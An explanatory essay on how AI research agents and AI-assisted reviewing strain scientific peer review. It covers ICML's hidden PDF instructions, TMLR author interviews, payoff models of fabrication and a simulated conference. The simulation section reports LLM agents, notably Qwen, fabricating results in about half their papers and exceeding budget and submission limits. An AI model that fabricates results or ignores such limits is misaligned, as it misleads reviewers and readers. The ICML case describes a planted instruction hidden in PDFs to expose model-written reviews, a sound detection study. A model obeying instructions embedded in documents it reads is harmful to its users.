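A paper optimised for a language model can also benefit at a venue that officially uses human reviewers, if those reviewers use AI. ICML 2026 put hidden instructions in submitted PDFs that told a model to include two unusual phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The method mostly catches people who paste a model's output with little change, so the true number of violations was probably higher, as ICML's later survey also suggests.

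None of these checks can establish that an experiment took place. ICLR also forbids authors from misrepresenting results. That rule could cover reporting the best of 20 seeds as typical performance, but proving a violation would require the full run history. Padding and repackaging usually don't break any rules.

### Questioning authors about their own papers

Editors can also ask authors to explain their work. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this in August 2026 and described it in a post, *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports the results in *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来*.

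Shah informally chose ten papers that TMLR was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the meeting. The other seven meetings went as follows:

| Result of the meeting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Author answered every question | 1 |
| Author explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |

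Two authors who had failed to answer basic questions later sent written answers, which an AI-text detector rated as entirely AI-generated. TMLR rejected all ten papers and allowed only one author to resubmit. That author had answered every question but had made a major error in one of the main claims.

When a research agent wrote the paper, questions like these test whether the named author understands it well enough to take responsibility for it. They do not test whether the paper is right, as the one successful interview shows. An author could pass after carefully studying a fabricated paper, and an author who fails may still have submitted a correct one. Interviews can still reveal some experimental shortcuts that are not visible in the manuscript. While explaining an analysis, one author inadvertently described p-hacking, which means changing the analysis until the result is statistically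 significant.

The trial did not include, for comparison, papers that TMLR was sending to reviewers, so it is unknown how often researchers with better papers would fail. It also took Shah 20 to 25 hours to handle eight papers. He and colleagues have since developed greCAPTCHA, which generates questions from a paper for its author to answer under supervision. In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than one on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. But even at the best setting the error rate was about 20%, so the test could wrongly fail one real author in five, which is too many for automatic rejection.

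### When fabrication pays

A simple calculation shows how the chance of being caught and the length of a ban affect an author's incentives. Suppose the author submits one paper per review round. Let *a* be the acceptance rate of honest papers, *f* the acceptance rate of fabricated papers that escape detection, *d* the chance of being caught, and *L* the number of rounds in a ban. A caught author loses the paper and *L* rounds of honest submissions. Fabrication brings more expected acceptances than honesty if

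(1 − *d*)·*f* − *d*·*L*·*a* > *a*, or equivalently *d* < (*f* − *a*) / (*f* + *L*·*a*)

ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026, so let *a* be 0.274. Nobody has measured *f* at a real conference. The AI panel in BadScientist accepted an average of 47% of fabricated papers at its stricter threshold, so 0.5 is a reasonable illustration:

| Penalty if caught | Fabrication pays if the chance of being caught is below |
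|---|---|
| Rejection of the paper only | 45% |
| One-round ban | 29% |
| Two-round ban | 22% |
| Seven-round ban | 9% |

If the leading conferences together offer a deadline about every seven weeks, seven rounds take about a year. The calculation leaves out the labour that fabrication saves, and including it would raise these limits.

The real chance of being caught is unknown. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. The analysis shows that reviewers miss some fabrications, but it doesn't show what share they catch. Invented results are probably harder to catch than invented references, because a reviewer can look up a reference.

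A ban deters only authors who could get honest papers accepted. An author whose honest papers would never be accepted (*a* = 0) expects to gain from fabrication whenever the chance of being caught is below 100%, leaving aside the effort and expense of producing the paper.

Research agents also make it cheap to submit many papers. Suppose an author submits five fabricated papers in each permitted round. The venue catches each with an independent probability of 29%, and any catch leads to a one-round ban. The chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.71⁵ ≈ 0.82, so over the long run the author averages

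(5 × 0.71 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.82) ≈ 0.98 acceptances per round

This is more than three times the 0.274 from one honest paper, even though fabricating one paper at a time would only break even. If the venue instead rejected all of an author's papers once it proved one was fabricated, the average would fall to about 0.25.

A limit on submissions also reduces this advantage. In 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and only one of those papers may have no author who qualifies as a reviewer. The limit of 20 hardly affects the example above, but the limit of one would stop a newcomer from submitting all five papers. ICLR acknowledges that qualified reviewers may trade "gift authorships", which would let others avoid the limit of one.

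### A simulated conference

*When Reviews Gate Access* simulates similar incentives. It mainly studies reviewers who favour allies or mark down rivals, but its simulated authors can also fabricate results. In each round, an author can skip an idea, write an honest paper with more or less effort, or invent a result. An invented result makes a paper look stronger, but each of the paper's four reviewers may detect it, and an author who is caught sits out two rounds. When reviewers are honest, 3.3% of submissions are fabricated, and the reviewers catch 75% of those.

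At that detection rate, fabrication would not benefit an average author in the calculation above. Even if every undetected fabrication were accepted, only 25% would succeed, less than 27.4%. The fabrications in the simulation may therefore come from authors with weak ideas or small budgets, or from randomness in the simulated choices.

The simulation is based partly on conference data, with an acceptance rate of 27% and reviewers who disagree about as often as the committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. The length of the ban and the advantage of a fabricated paper are assumptions. The fabrication and detection rates reportedly agree with a 2009 analysis of surveys on scientific misconduct. But surveys of scientists cannot show how many fabricated papers reviewers catch, and these surveys predate research agents.

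In another version, language models made the authors' decisions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fabricated less than 1% of its papers, while Qwen3.7-Flash fabricated 51% to 56% under the same rules, so penalties alone may not determine how often research agents fabricate. But about half of Qwen's decisions would have exceeded its budget or submission limit, so it may not have weighed the payoffs correctly.

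The simulation also suggests that basing submission limits on authors' past scores is risky, because reviewers can then hold back rivals by marking down their papers. Reviewers took 61% of their opportunities to do this, compared with 10% under a fixed limit, and the total value of accepted papers fell by 13.5%, compared with 1.5%.

### Cheap papers and cheap reviews

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* models how authors and reviewers can encourage each other's shortcuts. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of quality. If an acceptance is worth 1, an author's average payoff in the main example is:

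| Research | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

The first number in each sum is the chance of acceptance and the second is the cost of the research. If *y* is the share of reviews that are proxy assessments, acceptance-oriented research has an advantage for authors of −0.1 + 0.4*y*, so it is the better choice for them when *y* exceeds 25%. If *x* is the share of authors who do this research, proxy assessment has an advantage for reviewers of −0.2 + 0.4*x*, so it is the better choice for them when *x* exceeds 50%. This advantage grows with *x* because more such papers mean more work for reviewers.

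Each practice spreads when it pays better:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(−0.1 + 0.4*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(−0.2 + 0.4*x*)

If 40% of authors and 20% of reviews initially use the lower-effort practices, both shares shrink towards zero, but if the shares start at 60% and 30%, both grow towards 100%. Both outcomes are stable because neither group gains by changing while the other stays the same. When only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting shares and on how fast each group adapts.

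The venue accepts 65% of submissions in both stable states, so no one could tell from publication counts which state it was in. If an acceptance-oriented paper that gets accepted has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 in the first state to 0.39 in the second. If it has 120% of the value, the second state is better for science.

Faster production can remove the careful state. An author who can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time needed for one exploratory paper gets 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper. Acceptance-oriented research is then the better choice for the author even if every reviewer is careful.

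A venue could reverse the cycle by paying for careful reviews that decide the outcome for a large enough share of papers. If that share is *A* and all other reviews are proxy assessments, exploratory research has the higher payoff when −0.1 + 0.4(1 − *A*) < 0, so *A* must exceed 75%. Rewarding careful reviewers could also work, and the reward could end once careful reviewing and exploratory research can sustain each other. The example does not subtract the cost of either policy.

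All the inputs in this model are illustrative. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* collects real data on submissions and reviewers' use of AI, but does not use them to set the payoffs. Nobody has measured whether proxy reviewing increases the relative reward for acceptance-oriented research, or whether such research leads reviewers to check less. The repackaging experiments suggest that AI reviewers reward presentation, but they compared versions of the same paper, not two kinds of research. A real venue could not adopt the 75% figure as a target, because the result depends on authors' choices affecting reviewers. When the model's tests removed that effect, both starting points led back to careful review.
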